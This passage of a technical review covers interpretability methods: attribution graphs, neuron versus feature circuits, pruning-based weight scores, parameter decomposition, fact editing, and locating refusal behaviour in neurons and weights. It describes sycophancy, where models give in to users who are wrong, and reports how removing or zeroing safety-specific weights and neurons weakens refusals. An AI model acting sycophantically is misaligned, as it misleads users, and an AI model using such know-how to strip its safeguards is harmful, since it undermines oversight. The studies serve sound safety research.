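The result is an attribution graph, which shows the direct effects among features, input tokens and logits. Even inside the replacement model, where the contributions are exact, the edges alone aren't enough to predict the effect of every intervention. In the example, the edges from the two sources add up to 1.1, but removing both sources would lower the target's activation by only 0.9, because its input would fall to −0.2 and its activation can't go below zero.

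A larger problem is that the replacement model, even with the best transcoder, matched the original model's top next-token prediction on only about half of prompts. For each prompt under study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, so that the final output matches the original model's. These terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. When much of an answer traces back to them, the graph shows that something influenced the answer, but not what it was or how the model computed it.

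Researchers check the graphs by changing features in the original model. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This result confirms that the group of features has the predicted effect, but it is a much weaker test of the graph's hundreds of individual edges. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

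Freezing attention also means that a graph shows what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the position it copied from. On the Mary-and-John task, some heads work mainly by changing where the name-mover heads attend, so their influence would be missing from the graph.

One can recover part of this by splitting the attention score itself. The query and the key are both sums over features, so with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as the head's query and key matrices and normalization held fixed, the score contains one term for each pair of features:

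$$\text{score} = \sum_{s,t} a_s a_t\; d_s^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_t + \dots$$

The omitted terms involve errors and constants. A large term might show that a head attends because a feature for "looking for a name" interacts with one for "this is a name". Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic extended attribution graphs in this way in 2025. The terms explain the score before the softmax, so a term's effect on the attention weight also depends on the scores at all other positions.

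### The case for ordinary neurons

Part of the argument for learned features is that neuron circuits are far too large. Arora and colleagues dispute this and attribute much of the size gap between neuron and feature circuits to how earlier studies defined a neuron. Marks and colleagues counted any single coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including coordinates of attention and MLP layer outputs. Arora and colleagues instead score the values inside the MLP, just after its nonlinearity.

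The difference matters because each of these inner neurons writes a whole vector to the residual stream. For example, if a neuron has output vector $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, the gradient is 1 in every coordinate, and the neuron's activation changes by 2, then the neuron gets a score of 4. Scoring the MLP's output instead splits this into four coordinates with a score of 1 each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, so one neuron's effect can be spread over thousands of scores.

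On the same kinds of agreement sentences, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of inner neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Switching to RelP closed the gap to features of the MLP output, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

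This refutes the claim that neuron circuits must be large, but the result has limits. The study ablated MLP neurons but left attention heads working normally, and these can carry information about the subject to the verb. The figure of 200 is therefore not comparable with the 100 nodes in Pythia 70M, where the circuit also had to include the relevant attention features. Agreement is also a simple choice between two verb forms. When Arora and colleagues tested edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to read.

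A small circuit can still be hard to understand. To address this, Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that Lindsey and colleagues had found among features. Rescaling any group except "state" changed the model's answer in the expected way. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the neurons by their descriptions and set the strength of each intervention by hand, so the example isn't a fair sample.

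They tested a single neuron more systematically, varying the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value across 50 questions about state capitals. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state.

Several studies from autumn 2026 make a broader case. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its MLPs, called "experts", for each token. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons also had only one role, or one far more important than the rest, when the researchers judged roles by the circuits a neuron takes part in rather than the text that activates it.

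Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what neurons contribute. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, the author of a gospel and the password cracker John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so readable neurons don't guarantee small circuits.

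Model size further complicates the claim of sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. Predicting ordinary text takes many abilities at once, so this doesn't contradict the small agreement circuit, but it does mean that results from one sparse model shouldn't be generalised to others.

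Neurons now seem the better starting point when no good autoencoder or transcoder exists for a model, because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. The classifier experiment is still a good argument for learned features when a person has to judge what each part means, although nobody has rerun it with inner neurons and the newer descriptions. Papers that claim an advantage for learned features should at least include inner neurons, scored with RelP, as a baseline.

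### Feature attribution in 2026

Attribution graphs have become a standard tool for open models. The *circuit-tracer* library computes them from trained transcoders and lets users change features to test the result. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, the library supports models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and other groups have written their own versions.

Features with similar descriptions can have different effects, which is a persistent difficulty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the colour of grass, which activates two features that both appear to mean "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature turned out to feed into features for numerical colour codes. When the prompt asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the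 answer to the code for blue.

The Anthropic researchers then tested whether a feature's downstream connections help predict its effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, the right feature's rank averaged 0.446 when they gave Claude only the usual descriptions, hardly better than guessing, and 0.355 when they added the downstream features. With only ten groups, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to test a feature before relying on its label.

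Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words, rather than as a list of features, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions are much easier to read than a graph, but they can't replace attribution because they don't measure how much each thing they mention affected the output.

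Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-standing goal of understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, which motivated much of this work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team now prioritises research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activations and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly.

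## Attribution to weights

A neuron or feature has an activation only while the network processes a particular input, but the weights that produce the activation are the same for every input. Ablating a neuron on one prompt shows what the answer to that prompt depended on, whereas deleting a weight changes the model on all prompts. Researchers who want to shrink a model or change a fact it has learned need to know which weights to alter.

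Weight scores and activation scores are closely related. Suppose a layer combines its inputs $x_j$ into outputs $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. On a single token, multiplying a weight by the slope of the metric $M$ with respect to it gives

$$W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial W_{ij}} = W_{ij}\,x_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial y_i}.$$

Summing the weight scores over $j$ gives $y_i\,\partial M/\partial y_i$, which is gradient times activation. The weight scores therefore divide an output's score among the weights that feed into it. On a longer text, each weight's score is the sum of its contributions at every position, and these can cancel.

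### Early pruning scores

Weight scores come from pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. In 1989, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, attached an imaginary gate $\alpha_i$ to each unit, with 1 leaving the unit alone and 0 removing it. Measuring the effect of every removal would take a pass through the training data per unit, so they estimated the rise in the error $E$ from the slope at the gate:

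$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}.$$

Since the gate multiplies the unit's activation, this approximation equals the gradient times the activation, with the sign reversed. Attribution patching uses the same approximation, but with a corrupted activation instead of zero.

Mozer and Smolensky also encountered the method's main weakness. They trained a small network on a rule that covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, with one exception. One hidden unit handled the rule and another handled the exception. With squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, so the exception unit wrongly ranked higher. This happened because the slope of a squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the rule's cases best. When they switched to absolute error, whose slope doesn't shrink, the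 rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17.

A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the training error but used its curvature instead of its slope. Their score for a weight $u_k$ is

$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2,$$

where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the error is roughly quadratic, and that the effects of deleting several weights add up. In a digit classifier with 2,578 parameters, the predicted error matched the actual error for about the first 800 deletions and then fell behind it. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no loss of performance.

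The assumption that effects add up ignores interactions between weights. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) used the full matrix of second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

### Why the slope vanishes for one metric and not another

At a minimum of the training loss, the average slope with respect to every weight is zero, because otherwise a small change to the weight would lower the loss. Take a model with a single weight $w$, a loss of $(w - t)^2$, and two training examples with targets $t$ of 1.9 and 2.1. Training ends at $w = 2$, where the slopes on the two examples are 0.2 and −0.2. Their average is zero, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting the weight is also zero, but deleting it raises the average loss by 4. The second derivative is 2, so the Optimal Brain Damage estimate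 is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$, which is exact.

If the metric is $3w$ instead, its slope is 3, and the first-order estimate of deleting the weight is −6, which is also the exact change. Training minimised the loss, so the slope of a different quantity need not be zero. This is why gradient scores for a logit difference work on fully trained models. Even the training loss usually has a nonzero slope on a single prompt or a narrow task, because only the slope averaged over the training data is zero.

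Taking absolute values before averaging also avoids the zero. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) did this with gradient times activation. In the one-weight example, the absolute score is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ on both examples, a tenth of the true damage. If the targets were 1 and 3, the damage would be the same but the score would be 4, because the score depends on how strongly the examples pull the weight in different directions.

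That can still be a good guide to damage. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) instead squares the score, using $(g_m w_m)^2$ for a weight $w_m$ with gradient $g_m$, and relates it to Fisher information. If a model predicts probabilities that match the data, the average squared gradient equals the average curvature, so the squared score averages to twice the Optimal Brain Damage score without requiring second derivatives.

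The evidence for first-order scores is good but not uniform. In the 2016 study, the researchers removed each of the 4,224 feature maps (filter outputs) of an image classifier tuned to recognise birds and measured the damage. Within layers, the first-order score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the damage, compared with 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for the size of the weights. Across layers, its correlation was only 0.14 until they rescaled the scores in each layer. On a network trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, Optimal Brain Damage did better across layers, with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.55 for the rescaled first-order score.

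Attention heads can have gates too. Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output by a gate $\xi_h$ and score the head by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi_h}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on input $x$. They used the score to remove the least important heads. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) removes the most important heads for each task instead, to study how heads specialise.

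### SNIP and Wanda

Two simpler scores for single weights are common in work on language models. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, designed theirs for pruning a network before training, when the slopes of the loss are generally not zero. The score is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient:

$$S^{\text{SNIP}}_{ij} = \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of a weight by the norm of the input that the weight reads, taken over all tokens in a sample of text:

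$$S^{\text{Wanda}}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2.$$

Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output $i$. On a single token, SNIP and Wanda would rank the weights of one output identically, because their scores differ only by the factor $|\partial L/\partial y_i|$, which is the same for all of those weights. With more tokens, the two rankings can differ.

Suppose one output is a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights 2 and 1. The inputs are (3, 0) on token A and (0, 2) on token B. The quantity of interest is $M = 0.1\,y_A + y_B$, which depends weakly on the output at A and strongly on the output at B. We can apply SNIP's formula to $M$ in place of the loss.

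| Weight | Wanda | SNIP | Fall in $M$ if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, active on token A | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1, active on token B | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

Wanda would delete the second weight and SNIP the first. SNIP's choice is correct for $M$, but Wanda's score measures exactly how much the layer's own output changes when the weight is deleted. This makes Wanda suitable for compressing a model that should keep working on all kinds of text. SNIP is better for finding the weights behind one behaviour, provided the first-order approximation holds. SNIP takes more memory, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) still names the overhead of computing and storing gradients as the main drawback of gradient-based scores.

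### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

A single weight is rarely a meaningful unit, since it can take part in many computations, and each computation can involve many weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of learned vectors, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$. Each $P_c$ is meant to be one mechanism and can span several layers.

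Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components with three losses. One makes them add up to the original weights. Another makes a few of them enough to reproduce the output on any given input. The last penalises complicated components, meaning those whose matrices have high rank or span many layers. To decide which components an input needs, APD estimates the effect of removing each one from an output $f$ as

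$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot P_c,$$

combines the estimates over all outputs, and keeps those with the highest scores. It then runs the network with only these components and trains them to match the original output.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks where they believed they knew the correct decomposition. One network compresses five input features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, so each feature's mechanism should be one column of the weight matrix. Standard matrix factorisation could find at most two components, but APD found all five. APD also separated 100 simple functions that another network computed with only 50 neurons.

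APD needs careful tuning, including choosing in advance how many components to keep, and each component takes as much memory as the whole network. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can also distort its gradient scores. Such errors affect APD's training as well, because the scores determine which components learn to reproduce the output.

### Replacing gradients with random ablation

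Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradient scores. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces $U_c V_c^\top$, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A small trained network predicts each piece's importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for the current input. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number,

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$

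and runs the network. A piece with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importances, so the only way to do well is to give low importance to pieces that the network can do without in any combination.

This also helps when two parts are redundant, a case where gradients can miss both. Suppose each part contributes 1 to an output of $\min(a + b, 1)$ and SPD predicts an importance of 0 for both. Their random multipliers then add up to less than 1 half the time, which lowers the output, so training raises at least one of the importances.

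The table compares how well the two methods recovered the columns of the toy model's weight matrix. Direction is the average cosine similarity between the recovered and true columns, and length is the average ratio of recovered length to true length. A perfect result is 1 for both.

| Toy model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
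| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD failed to find the right components in the models with an extra matrix. SPD was also less sensitive to its settings. But SPD differs from APD in several ways, including that it uses rank-one pieces and doesn't fix the number of active components, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from dropping gradients.

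The two methods also gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. APD split the network's output matrix into about 100 mechanisms, while SPD treated it as one. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD split the matrix because it uses a fixed number of active components. But they were unsure of the correct answer beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence than those in the table.

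### Parameter decomposition in language models

In 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using optimizer-chosen ablations as well as random ones. It found 9,972 active rank-one pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after only 12% of its training.

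The decomposition is also only partly robust. When the optimizer had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83. With 160 steps it was 25.3, so the output bore almost no relation to the original. The paper argues that complete robustness isn't desirable, but a divergence this large makes it hard to call the excluded pieces unused.

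The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, however, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the method to one weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B and tested whether a language model could tell what the resulting pieces respond to. They gave it five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick out the other one. The language model picked correctly 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It picked correctly 62% of the time with their own method, which ties each piece to a feature of the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output directly.

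This comparison favours their method on readability, but not necessarily on faithfulness. A piece can respond to a coherent set of texts without being a separate mechanism. They left out the training objective that checks whether unused pieces can be removed in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects on their results.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, reduces the compute by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. One large catch-all component handles everything else. They used this to extract the part of a four-layer model that processes CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. This seems more practical than decomposing all of a large model for anyone interested in only one of its behaviours.

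### Locating a fact and editing it

One use of weight attribution is to find where a model stores a fact and change it there. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Paris", then restores activations to measure which ones bring back the right answer. On average, the results pointed to early and middle MLP layers. Their editing method, ROME, therefore changes the output matrix of one such layer so that the model gives a new answer.

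Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts the best place to edit. For 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

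ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task that resembled tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing had some relation to success on this task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

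A simple explanation is that an edit can add a strong signal for "Rome" to the residual stream at one layer without changing the layer that adds "Paris". A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where a fact was stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines whether successful edits show where facts are stored. The question also applies to the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues validated partly by editing them.

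Later work has found further problems with tracing a fact to a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, and the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. But ROME edits a single layer, and knowing the region is not enough to choose that layer.

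*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working well in later layers where the tracing effect had declined. The high correlation in LLaDA is consistent with Hase and colleagues, since a method can identify the best layers on average without predicting which layer is best for a particular fact.

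In both models, gradient attribution and MLP ablation closely agreed with causal tracing, so the mismatch in Dream is not an approximation error that a better gradient method could fix. The edit locations were chosen by trying edits at different layers and token positions and measuring how well they worked.

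## Locating safety behaviour in neurons, weights and features

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is harder to trace than a stored fact because it has no single correct next word. A model can refuse by apologising, giving a warning or changing the subject, so researchers have to decide what counts as a refusal before scoring any component. Some search responses for stock phrases, some compare the logits of typical opening words, and some have another model judge the full response.

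To test whether a located part is necessary, researchers have to disable it, and this can weaken the model's safety.

### Weights that refusal does not share with general ability

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama 2 chat models. They computed each of two pruning scores, SNIP and Wanda, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on helpful answers to ordinary instructions.

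A weight that scores highly on refusals isn't necessarily specific to safety. To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and write a coherent reply, and the weights that do this matter for every other task too. Wei and colleagues therefore took the weights that ranked highly on refusals and removed those that also ranked highly on ordinary instructions.

About 3% of the weights remained. A parallel analysis divided each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and left about 2.5% of them. Removing either set sharply reduced refusals but only mildly affected performance on general benchmarks.

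In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is about 200 million weights. Because of the subtraction, the figure counts only weights that are important for refusal but not for other tasks, and leaves out the shared weights that refusal also needs. The remaining weights can be necessary for refusal, but they can't be the whole mechanism.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing these weights would stop later fine-tuning from undoing the safety training. Freezing them helped only when the fine-tuning changed the model slightly, which suggests that fine-tuning can create ways to bypass the original mechanism. They detected refusals by looking for typical phrases, so they could not distinguish a model that complied from one that declined in unusual words, a distinction that later studies found matters a great deal.

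### Neurons that change during safety training

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma before and after safety training. The training only rescaled the activations of MLP neurons, so each neuron kept its role and could be compared between the two versions.

Left to themselves, the two versions would write different responses, and the activations would differ partly because the text did. Chen and colleagues therefore ran both versions on the same response and scored each neuron by the typical size of the difference,

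$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_t^{\text{after}} - a_t^{\text{before}}\right)^2},$$

where $a_t$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ and the average covers all $T$ response tokens in the dataset.

This score shows only that a neuron changed. To test the top neurons' effect, they copied those neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier version as it wrote a response. They recomputed these activations for each new token, so the test covered whole responses.

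Chen and colleagues report that copying about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, recovered over 90% of the trained version's safety performance. That percentage is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of harmfulness scores, which a separate model assigned on a scale with no natural zero. The table gives a more informative measure, the share of the gap between the two versions that copying closed, calculated from the reported scores on four sets of harmful prompts.

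| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The neurons therefore account for most of the effect of safety training, including on prompts from sources not used to find them. Copying 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. This control is weaker than it looks because training generally changed random neurons less, so copying them alters the model less.

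The experiment tests sufficiency, not necessity. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons mattered for helpfulness, but with different activations. Setting the shared neurons to their activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe. "Safety neuron" is therefore a misleading name for at least some of these neurons.

### Fifty neurons for the wording of a refusal

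Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report a far smaller set. In Qwen3-4B, they traced much of the model's preference for opening with a refusal to 50 of its 350,208 MLP neurons. Their metric is a logit gap,

$$F = \bar z_{\text{refuse}} - \bar z_{\text{comply}},$$

the average logit of opening words such as "Sorry" minus the average logit of words such as "Sure".

They run the model on a prompt and on a slightly altered version of it, then score neuron $n$ as

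$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n.$$

Here $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation and $c_n$ is how far one unit of activation pushes the residual stream towards refusal words. If $c_n = 0.5$ and the activation falls from 4 to 1, the score is −1.5. The score has the same form as attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with $c_n$, which comes directly from the weights. Because $c_n$ covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, the method needs no backward pass. Liu and colleagues call the score signed, but they combine scores across prompts by taking the root mean square, which removes the sign from the final ranking.

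They then tested the top 50 neurons in three ways:

| Test | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the neurons to zero on harmful prompts | Logit gap fell by 64% |
| Sufficiency | Copy their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones | 89.5% of the gap explained, and all 6 harmless prompts refused |
| Restoration | Return them to their original values on the altered prompts | 107.7% of the gap restored |

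Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by only 0.2%. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the gap by 57% on 200 new harmful prompts, so the effect was not limited to the 16 prompts used to find them.

Liu and colleagues read the responses to 520 harmful prompts and found that zeroing the neurons had mostly changed how the model refused, even though these tests make the neurons look like its refusal mechanism. In 57% of cases, the response changed from a stock phrase such as "I'm unable to assist" to a statement that the request was illegal or unethical. Only three responses counted as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers.

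The logit gap missed this because it compares only two kinds of opening. A response that starts by describing the crime and calling it illegal begins with neither "Sorry" nor "Sure". Liu and colleagues had found that the sign of the gap predicted the normal model's behaviour on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts, but this doesn't establish that the gap still tracks the decision after an intervention.

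Wording and decision are not completely separate. Another 18% of responses were unclear, and some of these began an article or a story before changing direction. The paper also reports that zeroing the neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance on the original prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 3 in 520 in the larger test. The smaller test probably counted any response without the usual refusal formula as compliance. Even so, the larger test is good evidence that these neurons mainly control wording.

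This also helps explain why Chen and colleagues needed 20,000 neurons in Llama 2, which has about as many neurons in total as Qwen3-4B. They were trying to reproduce the safety of whole responses, while Liu and colleagues were explaining a preference between opening words.

The neurons that rank highest also depend on the choice of opening words and the topic of the prompts. When Liu and colleagues used a completely different refusal word, only 30% of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. The most important neuron for refusals in general ranked below 500th for prompts about suicide.

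### Perturbation probing against gradient scores

Liu and colleagues argue that gradients find neurons that matter for any task, whereas their method finds neurons specific to one behaviour. This seems wrong in principle, because the gradient of the refusal gap is specific to that gap. Their comparison doesn't clearly favour either approach. The table shows how much the gap changed when they zeroed the 50 highest-ranked neurons from each method. A larger fall means the method found neurons with more effect on the gap.

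| Model | Gradient | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Perturbation probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | −31.6% | −29.6% | −29.8% | −29.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | −51.7% | −45.1% | −37.5% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −37.4% | −46.7% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −40.8% | −54.6% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.8% | −40.3% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −38.2% | −41.5% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

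Liu and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model family. Gradient methods did better on both Llama models, possibly because gradients include a neuron's effects through later layers, which $c_n$ omits. Results within the Qwen family were mixed. Perturbation probing was clearly better on Qwen3 4B, the model they studied most closely. Integrated gradients did better on both Qwen2.5 models, although with only ten neurons, perturbation probing led on Qwen2.5 14B by 50.7% to 48.5%.

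Model families also differ in how much a small set of neurons can explain. Zeroing the top 50 neurons identified by perturbation probing lowered the gap by 61% in Qwen3 4B and 39% in Gemma 3 4B, but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B. A count of safety neurons from one model therefore doesn't apply to others.

### Neurons behind two kinds of sycophancy

Liu and colleagues used the same method to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They put 30 factual questions to Qwen3.5 2B and challenged the model after it had answered correctly. It gave in on 36.7% of the questions, and zeroing 20 neurons reduced this rate to 0%.

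But zeroing the ten most important of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in a user's first message. Before the change, it had corrected them in about half of 200 such prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever it has just read, which helps when the user is wrong but hurts when the model's own earlier answer was right.

Doubling the ten neurons' activations raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. If the explanation is right, the doubling might also make the model give in more often when a user challenges a correct answer. Testing only one kind of sycophancy would have suggested that the neurons were simply good or bad.

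### Control neurons and repeated rounds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used stricter statistics on ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They began with about a million candidate neurons per model. They count each coordinate of the attention outputs and of the MLP's internal values as a neuron, so their totals are not directly comparable with those of Liu and colleagues.

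Li and colleagues first used a linear classifier to narrow the candidates to about 2,000 whose activations differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe requests it answered. They then took up to 500 of these, replaced each one's activation with its average on safe requests, and measured how much this lowered the total probability of words that typically begin a refusal.

Changing almost any neuron alters the output a little, so they did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average fall for candidate $n$, its test statistic is

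$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

Testing 500 neurons at the 5% level would produce about 25 false positives if none of them mattered. Li and colleagues used a correction that aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the confirmed neurons below 5%. It requires stronger evidence when few candidates pass. With 500 tests, confirming exactly 50 neurons requires the 50th-smallest p-value to be at most 0.005. They calculated the p-values by assuming that the effects of control neurons follow a normal distribution. If very large effects are more common than this distribution implies, some confirmed neurons may still be false positives.

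To find backup neurons, they fixed the confirmed neurons at their average activations on safe requests and repeated the whole search twice. The first round had found only 38% to 78% of the final set. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the three rounds confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

Some of the neurons found in later rounds may not be true backups, because removing confirmed neurons from the pool also lets the search test candidates that the first round never tested. Repeating the search without disabling the first group would help distinguish backups from neurons that had just not been tested yet. Either way, a single round missed many relevant neurons.

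The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons per model. Disabling them reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out prompts from the original sources and by 2 to 21 points on prompts from a different dataset. Most refusals usually remained, so these neurons were far from the whole mechanism.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting refusals, searching for stock phrases and having GPT-4o judge the full response. The table shows four of the ten models. The ratio is the fall in judged refusals divided by the fall in stock phrases, so a value near 0 means that mostly the wording changed.

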